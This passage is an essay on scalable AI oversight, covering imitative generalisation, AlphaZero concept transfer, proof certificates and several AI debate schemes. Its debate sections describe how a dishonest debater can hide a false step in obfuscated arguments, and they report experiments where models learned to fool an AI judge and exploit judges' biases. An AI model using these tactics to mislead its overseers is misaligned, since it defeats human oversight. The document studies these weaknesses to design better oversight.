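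A group also has to notice that it needs help. Christiano said that the system could admit ignorance about difficult philosophical questions or hand them to some other process. Wei Dai answered that realising it should do so already takes some competence. Similarly, someone who reads "un lapin" as "a rabbit" sees nothing wrong, so they have no reason to call a translator.

Checking results would help with this. A group that checked its past translations against those of fluent speakers would soon find that it did badly on idioms, even if it never noticed an idiom while translating. It could also learn which experts to trust without understanding how they work.

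*Towards formalizing universality* applies the same idea to rules. One of its examples is "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Nobody could derive this from general principles. But if people assume it and find that it correctly predicts many cases where they already know whether Bob lied, they have good reason to believe it. Even a stranger can then apply it to new cases, without an acquaintance's feel for when Bob is lying.

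### Learning rules that people can read

Christiano turned this idea into a training method in 2020 and called it learning the prior. Beth Barnes explained it the following year under the name imitative generalisation. The method addresses a weakness of ordinary machine learning: a system may fit its training examples by relying on a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. For example, a system that has only seen huskies in snow may learn to identify them by the snow.

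In imitative generalisation, a computer searches for a written hypothesis, called z, that explains the examples. People judge two things about each z. The first is its prior probability, which is how plausible it seems before they look at the data. The second is how well it predicts the data, which they find out by reading z and using it to guess the label y of each example x. The search looks for the z that maximises

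P(z) × P(y₁ | x₁, z) × P(y₂ | x₂, z) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, z).

People then use the winning z to label new examples, and an AI learns to imitate their labels. The machine searches for z, but how the lesson extends to new cases depends on what people find plausible.

Suppose people find "huskies look like wolves" 100 times as plausible as "huskies are the dogs standing in snow". They label 99% of the photographs correctly with the snow rule and 95% with the wolf rule, because snow is easier to spot. Each photograph favours the snow rule by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. After 20 photographs the snow rule has gained a factor of about 2.3, but the wolf rule is still far ahead. The snow rule overtakes it after 112 photographs.

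So if every photograph shares the same coincidental feature, the data can outweigh people's good sense. The hypothesis "huskies look like wolves, and whoever took these photographs took them in snow" avoids this problem. It predicts the labels as well as the snow rule does, is much more plausible, and implies that people should ignore the snow in other photographs. The method depends on the search finding hypotheses like this one.

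A computer might find patterns in a million scans that no radiologist could describe, and write them up as a manual that other people could follow. If this worked, it would be the most direct way to rebuild tacit skill, because it wouldn't depend on radiologists being able to explain what they do.

However, the manual might be far too long. For translation, z would have to include a dictionary, a grammar, a list of idioms and whatever else makes a sentence sound natural. If it ran to millions of pages, nobody could read it all to judge its plausibility or use it. Christiano proposed letting people question an AI about z, or having AI systems debate it, so that each person deals with only a small part. This relies on decomposition again, so it is still unclear whether small judgements are enough. A false claim in the manual might also depend on so many pages that no debater could find the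 faulty one, a problem known as an obfuscated argument.

Sometimes z might be hard to understand at any length. *Towards formalizing universality* describes a hypothetical program that makes predictions by simulating a room atom by atom, with two people, Alice and Bob, inside it. The simulation contains much information about Alice, but none of it is labelled "Alice". To use it, somebody has to find a "bridging" hypothesis that identifies which atoms belong to her. Christiano hoped that finding the bridge would not be much harder than finding the simulation had been, and that people could recognize a correct bridge because it would explain many facts at once. He called this part of his argument speculative. He worried most about opaque computations that "just work".

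In the extreme case, z is the list of numbers in a neural network. People can't tell how plausible a list of a billion numbers is, so they can judge it only by its predictions, as ordinary machine learning already does. The overseers could reject such lists, but then the best hypothesis they can read may predict less accurately than the network. Any difference in accuracy reflects the part of the skill that the method has failed to put into words.

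### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to pass knowledge from an opaque network to human chess players. The network was part of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The researchers looked inside the network for ideas that human players did not have but could learn.

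AlphaZero's network turns every position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these lists that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. A later version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares this search to looking for a needle in a haystack because there are so many possible patterns.

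Most of the patterns were useless for teaching. To find the others, the researchers trained a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated a pattern and tested whether it then played more like AlphaZero in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the patterns. They then compared the rest with human games and removed 27.1% of those because they were not new, which left about 17 of every thousand original patterns.

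Schut and colleagues taught these concepts through prototypes, which are positions where a concept shows especially strongly, instead of trying to invent words for them. Four of the world's top grandmasters first chose moves in a set of prototypes, then studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

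Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, it is striking that players this strong learned anything from so few examples.

The lessons probably did not make AlphaZero's knowledge explicit. The grandmasters were shown positions and moves, and were tested on the moves they chose. They did not have to state a rule that another player could follow, though some could perhaps have put the ideas into words afterwards. They learned much as the British laser builders did when they copied a working machine. In Harth's terms, they may have gained new cognitive primitives.

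Teaching of this kind could still help an overseer. An expert who has learned a new concept can directly answer questions that she would previously have split up or got wrong. But the teaching improves the leaf judgements without making them easier for someone else to check. It also worked on people who already knew an enormous number of chess patterns, and there is no reason to expect the same result with novices who each have fifteen minutes.

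Outside chess, it can also be harder to tell whether this kind of teaching has worked. The grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they agreed with AlphaZero, which is a fair standard because AlphaZero wins its games. If an AI taught doctors or economists in this way, and nobody had an independent measure of success, their growing agreement with it would show only that they had learned to reproduce the AI's judgments, which might include mistakes.

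Other work suggests that much of what a strong chess program uses may be hard to match with human ideas. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a grandmaster-level network with 270 million parameters, built like a language model. They tried to tell from its internal activity whether a position involved human concepts such as control of the centre. Their accuracy was up to 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive the network's strongest play. An accuracy of 50% is chance if half the positions contain the concept.

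Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. But the last layers only have to produce a move, so the network may instead use the human concepts early on and then discard them. The accuracy figures fit both explanations. The AlphaZero study is better evidence that programs form their own concepts, since nearly three-quarters of the concepts it found teachable did not come from human games. It is also evidence that people can learn some of those concepts, at least from examples.

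## The case that intuition finds answers and explicit steps check them

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see that AlphaZero has won a game, even without understanding any of its concepts. Perhaps oversight can work the same way. An AI system could find answers by a method nobody understands, as long as it also supplied a certificate, meaning something that lets a person confirm that an answer is right even if they could not have found it. Only the checking would then have to be broken into small steps, not the expert skill used to find the answer. Debate allows this, but iterated amplification doesn't.

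### Sudden ideas and slow proofs

Mathematicians have long worked in roughly this way. Henri Poincaré described an example in *Science and Method* (1908). He had been studying what he later called Fuchsian functions, and had left the work for a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt completely certain, so he continued a conversation he had already begun and checked the result after he got home. Poincaré warned that this feeling of certainty is sometimes wrong and no weaker when it is, so the mathematician discovers the error only by trying to write the proof.

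Jacques Hadamard asked other mathematicians and scientists how they thought, and published the results in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). Albert Einstein replied that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. He thought in images, some visual and some muscular, and had to search laboriously for words afterwards. Hadamard concluded that conscious work must follow an insight, to verify it and put it in a form others can use. For example, once somebody has proved one of Ramanujan's formulas, people without his intuition can rely on it.

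Checking can be far cheaper than finding. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

According to a story Eric Temple Bell later told, Cole worked out the multiplication on a blackboard without saying a word, and afterwards said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Someone who tried one prime after another would have had to test more than ten million. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check the answer in a few minutes.

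### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026 an AI system helped produce a much more important example. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point (x, y, z) to another point. The derivatives of the three polynomials form a three-by-three table, whose determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, nearby points all land in different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points land in the same place, however far apart, and another polynomial map reverses the first.

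Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls a very casual post on X. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

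u³z + y²u(3u + 1),
y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1),
2x − 3x²y − x³z.

A checker first computes the determinant. Near the origin the three polynomials are roughly z, y and 2x, so the determinant at the origin is −2. In the full calculation all the other terms cancel, so it is −2 everywhere.

The checker then tries two points. At (0, 0, −1/4), u is 1 and the map gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), u is −1/2, and the coordinates are

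−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,
−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,
2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Both points land in the same place, so the conjecture is false.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called this an extremely quick verification and thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. The determinant could in principle have had about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which have to vanish, while three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

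The explanation came after the check. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic has three linear factors. Any of the three could be the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The counterexample is a disguised version of this multiplication, and a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also lands on (−1/4, 0, 0). Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one crucial step. People could accept the result without one, and the arithmetic would be just as convincing if the map had come from an untrusted system.

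Proving a general claim usually takes a long argument, though a single example can refute one. A computer can check the argument if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, reports that each came with a Lean proof that a machine can re-check. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean all but guarantees the correctness of an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids.

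Formal proof can even replace things that mathematicians simply see. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the company's program solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam exam, a very hard university competition, in Lean. People could sketch the idea behind one solution in a couple of paragraphs, but the Lean version ran to 2,054 lines. For another problem, a mathematician found an argument that is clear from a single picture of a grid of numbers, while the program worked through cases for 1,061 lines. The number of steps hardly matters because a computer checks them, and nobody has to see what the mathematician saw in the picture.

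### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. The Jacobian conjecture, for instance, is about number systems in which repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0. Without that condition it is false. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, x + x² has derivative 1 + 2x, which equals 1, yet it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. If someone forgot the condition when writing the conjecture in Lean, a program could correctly disprove the formal statement in a few lines without settling the real conjecture. An algebraist would probably notice the omission at once because she knows the subject well, but she might miss a similar slip among hundreds of lines of new definitions.

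Checking a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose may take a lot of expert time. First Proof tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, describes a June 2026 round in which four systems each attempted ten problems, with up to 24 hours for each problem. Thirty mathematicians then spent two days grading the forty answers, or about a day and a half of one mathematician's working time per answer if all thirty worked both days.

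Some of the correct proofs were so clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. The referees also noticed that some answers gave plenty of citations for routine steps but much less detail for the hardest ones. A formal proof would remove this difficulty, because Lean does not accept a gap at the hard part. But the referees also found some answers that were mathematically correct but followed published work so closely, without citing it, that a journal would have rejected them for plagiarism. A correct result may also not be worth having. A colleague of one of the organisers used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and one of them was very good. Correctness is also a poor guide to which mathematical answers people accept.

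William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand it. Many mathematicians were uneasy about the 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought they had little doubt that the theorem was true, but wanted to understand why. He had learned something similar from his early work on foliations, a topic in geometry. He proved theorems quickly and wrote them up for readers who already shared his insights, and within a few years most people had left the field. Later he put much more effort into passing on his way of thinking.

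In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen writes that he proved part of a result in 2016 and always meant to return to the rest, but OpenAI produced a proof first. He presumes the new proof is correct, since there is supposedly a Lean version, but says he will need time to digest it. He found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". This may not matter to an overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more if she has to decide what to do next, because a Lean proof gives her little idea of which similar claims are likely to be true.

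### When nobody can find the faulty step

Few questions outside mathematics have formal proofs, and researchers disagree about how easily anyone can verify even research like their own. Debate is meant to help with verification, but it works only if the honest debater knows where the flaw in the opposing argument is.

Édouard Lucas showed by an indirect test that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was not prime, but its factors remained unknown until Cole found them 27 years later. Suppose that in 1890, between the two results, Alice had claimed the number was prime. She only has to rule out factors up to its square root, about 12 billion, so she claims that there are none below 6 billion and none between 6 and 12 billion. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he has to guess which. Alice then splits the range he chose in half, and he guesses again. After about 34 rounds they reach a single number.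 Unless Bob guessed right every time, that number isn't a factor, and the judge finds that Alice is right about it. Bob won the debate about counting primes because he could count the primes in each half himself, but here he has no way to tell which half contains a factor.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Their *Debate update* used the same example with a much larger number, but they didn't think it would defeat debate in practice. Bob could show the judge the indirect test, and perhaps persuade her that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor. Barnes and Christiano were more troubled by debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they studied.

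To do so, the debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. She argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends each of those two statements in the same way. In a version that uses only formal logic, each round doubles the number of statements, and exactly one of them is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and neither debater knows which one is false. A judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

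Honest arguments can look much the same. In two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the debaters had written about 30 statements and completed less than half of the argument. To decide for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single statement.

Part of the problem is tacit knowledge. Suppose a ball on a string winds around a fixed pole, without gravity or friction, and the question is whether it speeds up. Bob has solved many problems like this and is sure that it doesn't. Alice says that it does, and gives forty plausible steps about forces, angles and small approximations. Bob finds her approach messy and is confident that it contains a mistake, but he can't say where. He can argue that the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion, so it can't change the speed. But he must justify every idea in this argument to a judge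 who knows no physics, and it soon becomes long too. Alice replies that it must contain a mistake, though she can't say where either, so the judge has two long arguments and the same objection to each.

Bob's feeling is good evidence because it comes from experience with many similar problems. One reply in the discussion under *Debate update* describes this kind of knowledge in physics, where someone with a lot of experience feels that one approach will get messy and another is cleaner. The reply suggests that debate probably works poorly for supervising what people learn from patterns in data. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% sure of an answer much more often than they can write an argument that would make a layperson 90% sure.

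This weakens the division between intuition that finds answers and steps that check them. Each of Alice's steps may be easy to judge, but knowing which one to check may take an expert's intuition. The debaters could write out every step and have them all checked, as in a later scheme called doubly-efficient debate, but this gives up debate's main advantage, that the judge sees only a small part of a long argument.

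### Probabilities instead of objections

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, makes a claim, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be true. Alice divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim until a person judges the last one. Alice gains points when Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she predicted and loses points when it is wrong in the other direction.

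In the argument about 2⁶⁷ − 1, Alice might divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that none contains a factor. Bob says that the whole claim is certainly false, but he gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice can gain only by knowing which ranges his 90% is too high or too low for. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average she gains nothing. Bob has told the judge exactly what he knows, which is that at least one range contains a factor. The physicist watching the ball could do the same without giving any reasons.

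Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power than she has can give probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. The result is limited in practice because the computation the proof allows Bob grows eightfold with each extra subclaim, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob also needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that training finds a Bob who is good enough.

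The scheme also has to be fair to Alice when she is right. Suppose her conclusion depends on all 100 subclaims in her argument, and all of them are true. Bob could say that one is false but he doesn't know which, and give each a 99% chance of being true. He would then be completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, so Alice would gain very little from challenging any of them.

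To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. Let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim's answer is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, however the errors are arranged,

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

Smaller values of ρ are better. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims has ρ = 100. Now suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. About 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If those 50 errors fall at random among the 200, each study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so ρ = 4.

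A true answer that has only unstable arguments loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the scheme can't tell such an argument from an obfuscated one, and they would rather reject a truth than reward a falsehood. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one bad step can ruin them, so they suggest checking mathematical claims in Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. (The first version of their theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected it.)

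Their guarantee for an honest Alice also requires her to know the correct answer to every subclaim that may come up, a condition that matters more for tacit knowledge. An AI system that recognised the right answer as people recognise a face, without knowing anything about the parts, could not meet it. The scheme therefore makes good use of an intuition that an argument is wrong, but helps much less when someone's correct answer is itself an intuition.

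*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler scheme for the same stable problems. Alice loses at once if Bob shows that her argument depends too heavily on single subclaims. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the form of the argument. If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, one error would change the result, so Bob can object. If she says that two-thirds do when the majority is against her, a random pick from the papers she counted has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one that doesn't support her. With three levels of this kind, the chance of following false claims all the way down is at least 1 in 64. Bob would need a few hundred debates to be nearly sure of catching her, while the full argument has 970,299 (99³) claims at the bottom level.

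Bob doesn't need to sense where the mistakes are, because a stable argument can reach a false conclusion only if it has many of them. Li and colleagues also prove that no scheme that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better on these problems. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano suspected that people could trust only arguments in which random checks would find a flaw if there were one. A debater who can sense where people's judgements are likely to go wrong might do better, but she would be using knowledge that this theory doesn't include.

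Experiments have not yet shown whether any of this works with hidden flaws. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play Alice and Bob in prover-estimator debates about long reading passages, but did not test obfuscated arguments. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and Alice's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, her subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the scheme's incentives and the way models learn, and say their result does not refute the theory. Their largest model had only eight billion parameters, so the models may also have been too weak.

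Ordinary debate has had more success in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton), a Google DeepMind team trained Alice to solve competition mathematics problems for an AI judge. Without an opponent, she learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy rose and then fell. Adding Bob as a critic closed about 45% of the gap between her best accuracy without him and her best when trained on the true answers. But Bob also learned to write in capital letters and insist that her solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The team had to limit the length of his criticisms because accuracy collapsed in early experiments without a limit. This Bob faced no extra penalty for claiming certainty, whereas an estimator loses points for probabilities that turn out to be wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate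 improved on hearing from a single AI adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

### Judgements with no short certificate

Some judgements may have no short certificate, stable or not. As in the game with the cat photographs, two debaters can agree about every pixel of a scan and still disagree about whether a shadow is a tumour. If the radiologist who calls it a tumour can't name the features she is relying on, the debaters have no smaller claim to argue about.

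Asking more radiologists protects against careless mistakes. If 200 out of 300 think the shadow is malignant, a few errors will not change the majority. But each vote is another judgement of the same kind, so if most radiologists misread this type of shadow, most of the votes will be wrong.

A biopsy could settle whether the radiologist is right without anyone explaining what she saw. Biopsies are too slow and invasive to do for every shadow, but the results from past patients would show how often she is right. An overseer could use that record to decide how far to trust her next judgement, even if they couldn't check it. The woman at the railway station has no such record for her impression that her friend is unhappy, unless her friends usually admit it later.

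## The case that every decomposition already relies on tacit judgement

An overseer can trust a radiologist on the basis of her past diagnoses, even if nobody can break her judgement into explicit steps. Several philosophers have argued that this reliance on tacit judgement isn't limited to unusually hard cases, because explicit checking also depends on judgements that nobody spells out. If they are right, decomposition can move tacit judgement into smaller questions but can't eliminate it.

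### Rules for applying rules

The simplest version of the argument dates from 1895, when Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined a conversation about a proof in geometry. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

(A) If two things are both equal to a third, they are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are both equal to a third length.

The Tortoise then challenges Achilles to make him accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write that down as a further premise, C, and accepts it, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then a premise E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

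The Tortoise has all the information he needs but never draws the conclusion, and adding premises cannot replace that step. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took the moral to be that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* extends the problem to rules of every kind. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. A second rule about how to apply the first may not help him, just as extra maxims didn't help Ryle's chess player. Wittgenstein concluded that people must be able to grasp a rule without using another rule to interpret it. Someone who follows a rule soon runs out of reasons and acts as they were trained to. This isn't arbitrary,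 because people with the same training go on in the same way. He observed that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether somebody has followed a rule.

Philosophers still disagree about how this is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Paul Boghossian argues that if people must infer what a rule requires, and inference is itself rule-following, the regress starts again. Alexander Miller replies that a trained person applies the rule without inference. On either view, writing down another rule would not help.

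Polanyi went furthest, calling wholly explicit knowledge "unthinkable". He imagined someone who learns a driving manual by heart without ever having seen a car. To drive, this person must first match the illustrations to the objects in front of them, then practise until they no longer have to concentrate on the text. The manual helps them only so far as they understand it tacitly.

The obvious objection is that computers apply rules without tacit judgement. When the proof checker Lean moves from A and B to Z, it does not need premise C, because its program makes the move mechanically. So the regress shows that something has to apply rules without consulting further rules, but a machine can do that. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, reply that an exact test only relocates the tacit part. The strongest theorem-proving systems use learned preferences that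 nobody can state to choose which steps to try, and the proof checker examines only the finished proof. This is true, but it is not a problem for an overseer who only wants to know whether the proof is correct.

Wittgenstein also refused to call the unexplained step an intuition. He argued that an inner voice that can guide someone correctly can also mislead them, so appealing to one explains nothing. His caution matters here because the regress argument is easy to overstate. It applies to adding 2 as much as to reading a scan, and adding 2 takes no expertise. In the debate about counting primes, the judge had to see that 91 ÷ 7 leaves no remainder, which most twelve-year-olds can do. The regress argument shows that some judgement will remain at the end of any decomposition, but we have to look at actual tasks to find out whether that judgement is difficult.

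### Three judgements about one X-ray

Suppose an overseer splits "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?" into three questions. Is there an opacity, a patch of lung that looks whiter than it should? Are its borders blurred or sharp? Where is it? The split is sensible because pneumonia often appears as a blurred white patch in one part of one lung.

Somebody still has to answer each question by looking. Polanyi mentions that medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in a lung X-ray. A beginner looking for an opacity sees ribs, blood vessels and the shadow of the breast, all whitish. The overseer could split the question again and ask whether a patch is brighter than the matching patch in the other lung, which a computer can measure. But somebody then has to decide how large a difference counts, and which patches match given that the heart takes up more room on the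 left.

Choosing the questions also takes tacit judgement. None of the three is about whether part of the lung has shrunk. A collapsed piece of lung also looks white, and one of the main signs that it isn't pneumonia is that the surrounding structures shift towards it. There is also no question about an older X-ray, which might show the same patch two years earlier. The diagnosis could therefore be wrong even if three people answered the three questions correctly. An experienced radiologist would probably notice what was missing, and the overseer could then add it to the list, but the overseer could not have found the gap from the three answers alone.

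Finally, somebody has to put the answers together. Say the patch is in the upper part of the right lung, with a border that is blurred above and sharp below. A sharp border often counts against pneumonia, but it doesn't here, because infection tends to stop at the thin fissure between one lobe of the lung and the next, leaving a straight edge. So the meaning of the answer about borders depends on the answer about location. The overseer can write this down as a rule, but whoever uses the rule must still recognise by eye when an edge lies along the fissure.

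In debate, the AI systems choose which questions to raise, so a debater who notices that nobody has mentioned a collapsed lung can say so. This is an advantage as long as the judge can tell that the omission matters.

Harth's *Intuition* identifies the step in each scheme that by definition cannot be decomposed. In debate, that step is judging the final statement, which the debaters would have split further if they could. In HCH, it is a person using the answers to her subquestions to answer her own question. She could ask another copy of herself how to combine those answers, but she would then have to decide what to do with that copy's advice. Like Achilles adding premises, she could keep consulting copies and still have to make that decision herself. Both steps happen entirely in a person's head and draw on what Harth calls cognitive primitives.

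The undecomposed step can still be small, such as adding two counts of primes, and few people would worry about that. But in the X-ray example, the person who combines the answers needs much of a radiologist's training.

### Treating the judge as a black box

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes this reliance explicit in a mathematical theory. It represents human judgement as an oracle, which in computer science is a black box that answers queries without revealing how. The written instructions for a task become a program, M, that can consult the oracle wherever the task requires judgement. The right answer is whatever M would produce if the oracle answered all its queries.

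In the simplest version, Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including her prediction of what a person would say at each point that calls for judgement. Bob checks the whole record and either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step. If it involves human judgement, a person answers the question, and the result decides the debate.

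Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of questions put to people is then constant, whether the instructions take a thousand steps or a billion. The method is "doubly efficient" because the debaters' work stays manageable too. For a task of T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The most efficient version allows cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater that cannot coordinate their answers. The judge can also read selected parts of the record. Without cross-examination, the judge has to read more, but the number of questions for people is still constant.

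In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later count the judge's reading more exactly. They show that for a computation of s elementary operations, the judge has to read at most about log₂ s + 3 bits. For a billion operations that is 33 bits, of which 30 locate the disputed operation and three give its two inputs and its output.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so another theorem in the 2023 work lets the oracle be random, with a fixed chance of answering yes to each query. In the example, a researcher uses published studies to find out whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions say to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which requires judging whether a flaw is clear. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects,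 raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

A debate needs more human answers when the oracle's answers are random. The number needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the oracle. If the chance of a yes changes by at most δ for every query, the chance that the whole task ends in a yes changes by at most K × δ. A plan that succeeds only if all of its 100 questions get a yes is as fragile as the argument with 100 necessary subclaims. Its K is about 100, so K² is about 10,000, and it would take less work to ask people every question. Debate greatly reduces the work only when no single kind of answer matters much.

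The proof's constant number of questions can also be very large. With K equal to 1, the published procedure requires Alice's prediction to be accurate to within 1/600, and checking this takes about 20 million human answers. Proofs of this kind usually use larger constants than necessary, and a practical version would require much less precision.

Besides a patient judge, the theorems require debaters who can predict what people would say about any query. They also assume that the task comes with written instructions, or at least that a person with enough time could check a full written argument for the answer. Alice can propose the plan instead of the researcher, with a justification for each step. The instructions then become "check that every step of the plan is clearly correct, and carry it out". This lets the AI choose how to split the task, but deciding whether each step is "clearly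 correct" still takes human judgement.

The theory doesn't limit how much skill a single query may require. The instructions for diagnosing pneumonia could be one line, "Ask a radiologist whether this X-ray shows pneumonia". The theorem holds for that program too, with one query, even though the diagnosis hasn't been broken into steps. So the theorem shows how few judgements an overseer may need to collect, but how hard those judgements are depends on who writes the instructions.

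The theory also doesn't allow for a mistaken judgement, because the oracle's answers define what is correct. If nearly all raters overlook a serious flaw in one of the caffeine studies, an honest Alice has to predict that they will overlook it, and the study stays in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong about some queries.

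### Whether the reliance is a defect

People who think this reliance is a defect can point to HCH, where copies of a single person fill every position. If she mistakes a collapsed lung for pneumonia, every copy will too, and consulting more copies won't help. If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. The majority of eleven identical copies of one judge will still be right only 70% of the time, because they all make the same mistakes.

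Real judges fall somewhere in between. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that language models often give the same wrong answer. People share weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that tricks such as needless jargon and padding moved the verdicts of 369 judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

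Shared errors are especially dangerous in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) focuses only on systematic errors by judges because it expects random ones to average out over many debates. If judges misread one kind of evidence in the same direction every time, training will reward a debater for using that evidence whenever it helps. A blind spot that might lead an expert to one wrong diagnosis in fifty could then come up in every debate where it is useful to an AI system searching for winning arguments.

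Defenders of decomposition can reply that, if the regress argument is sound, every form of oversight depends on unstated judgement, including the expert's verdict on the whole X-ray. Decomposition makes the judgements smaller, and small ones are easier to examine. An overseer can ask twenty people whether the border of a patch is blurred, reword the question, and mix in X-rays for which a more detailed scan has already settled the answer. If the twenty people split evenly, the overseer learns which part of the diagnosis is in doubt, which they couldn't learn from an expert who looks once and says "pneumonia".

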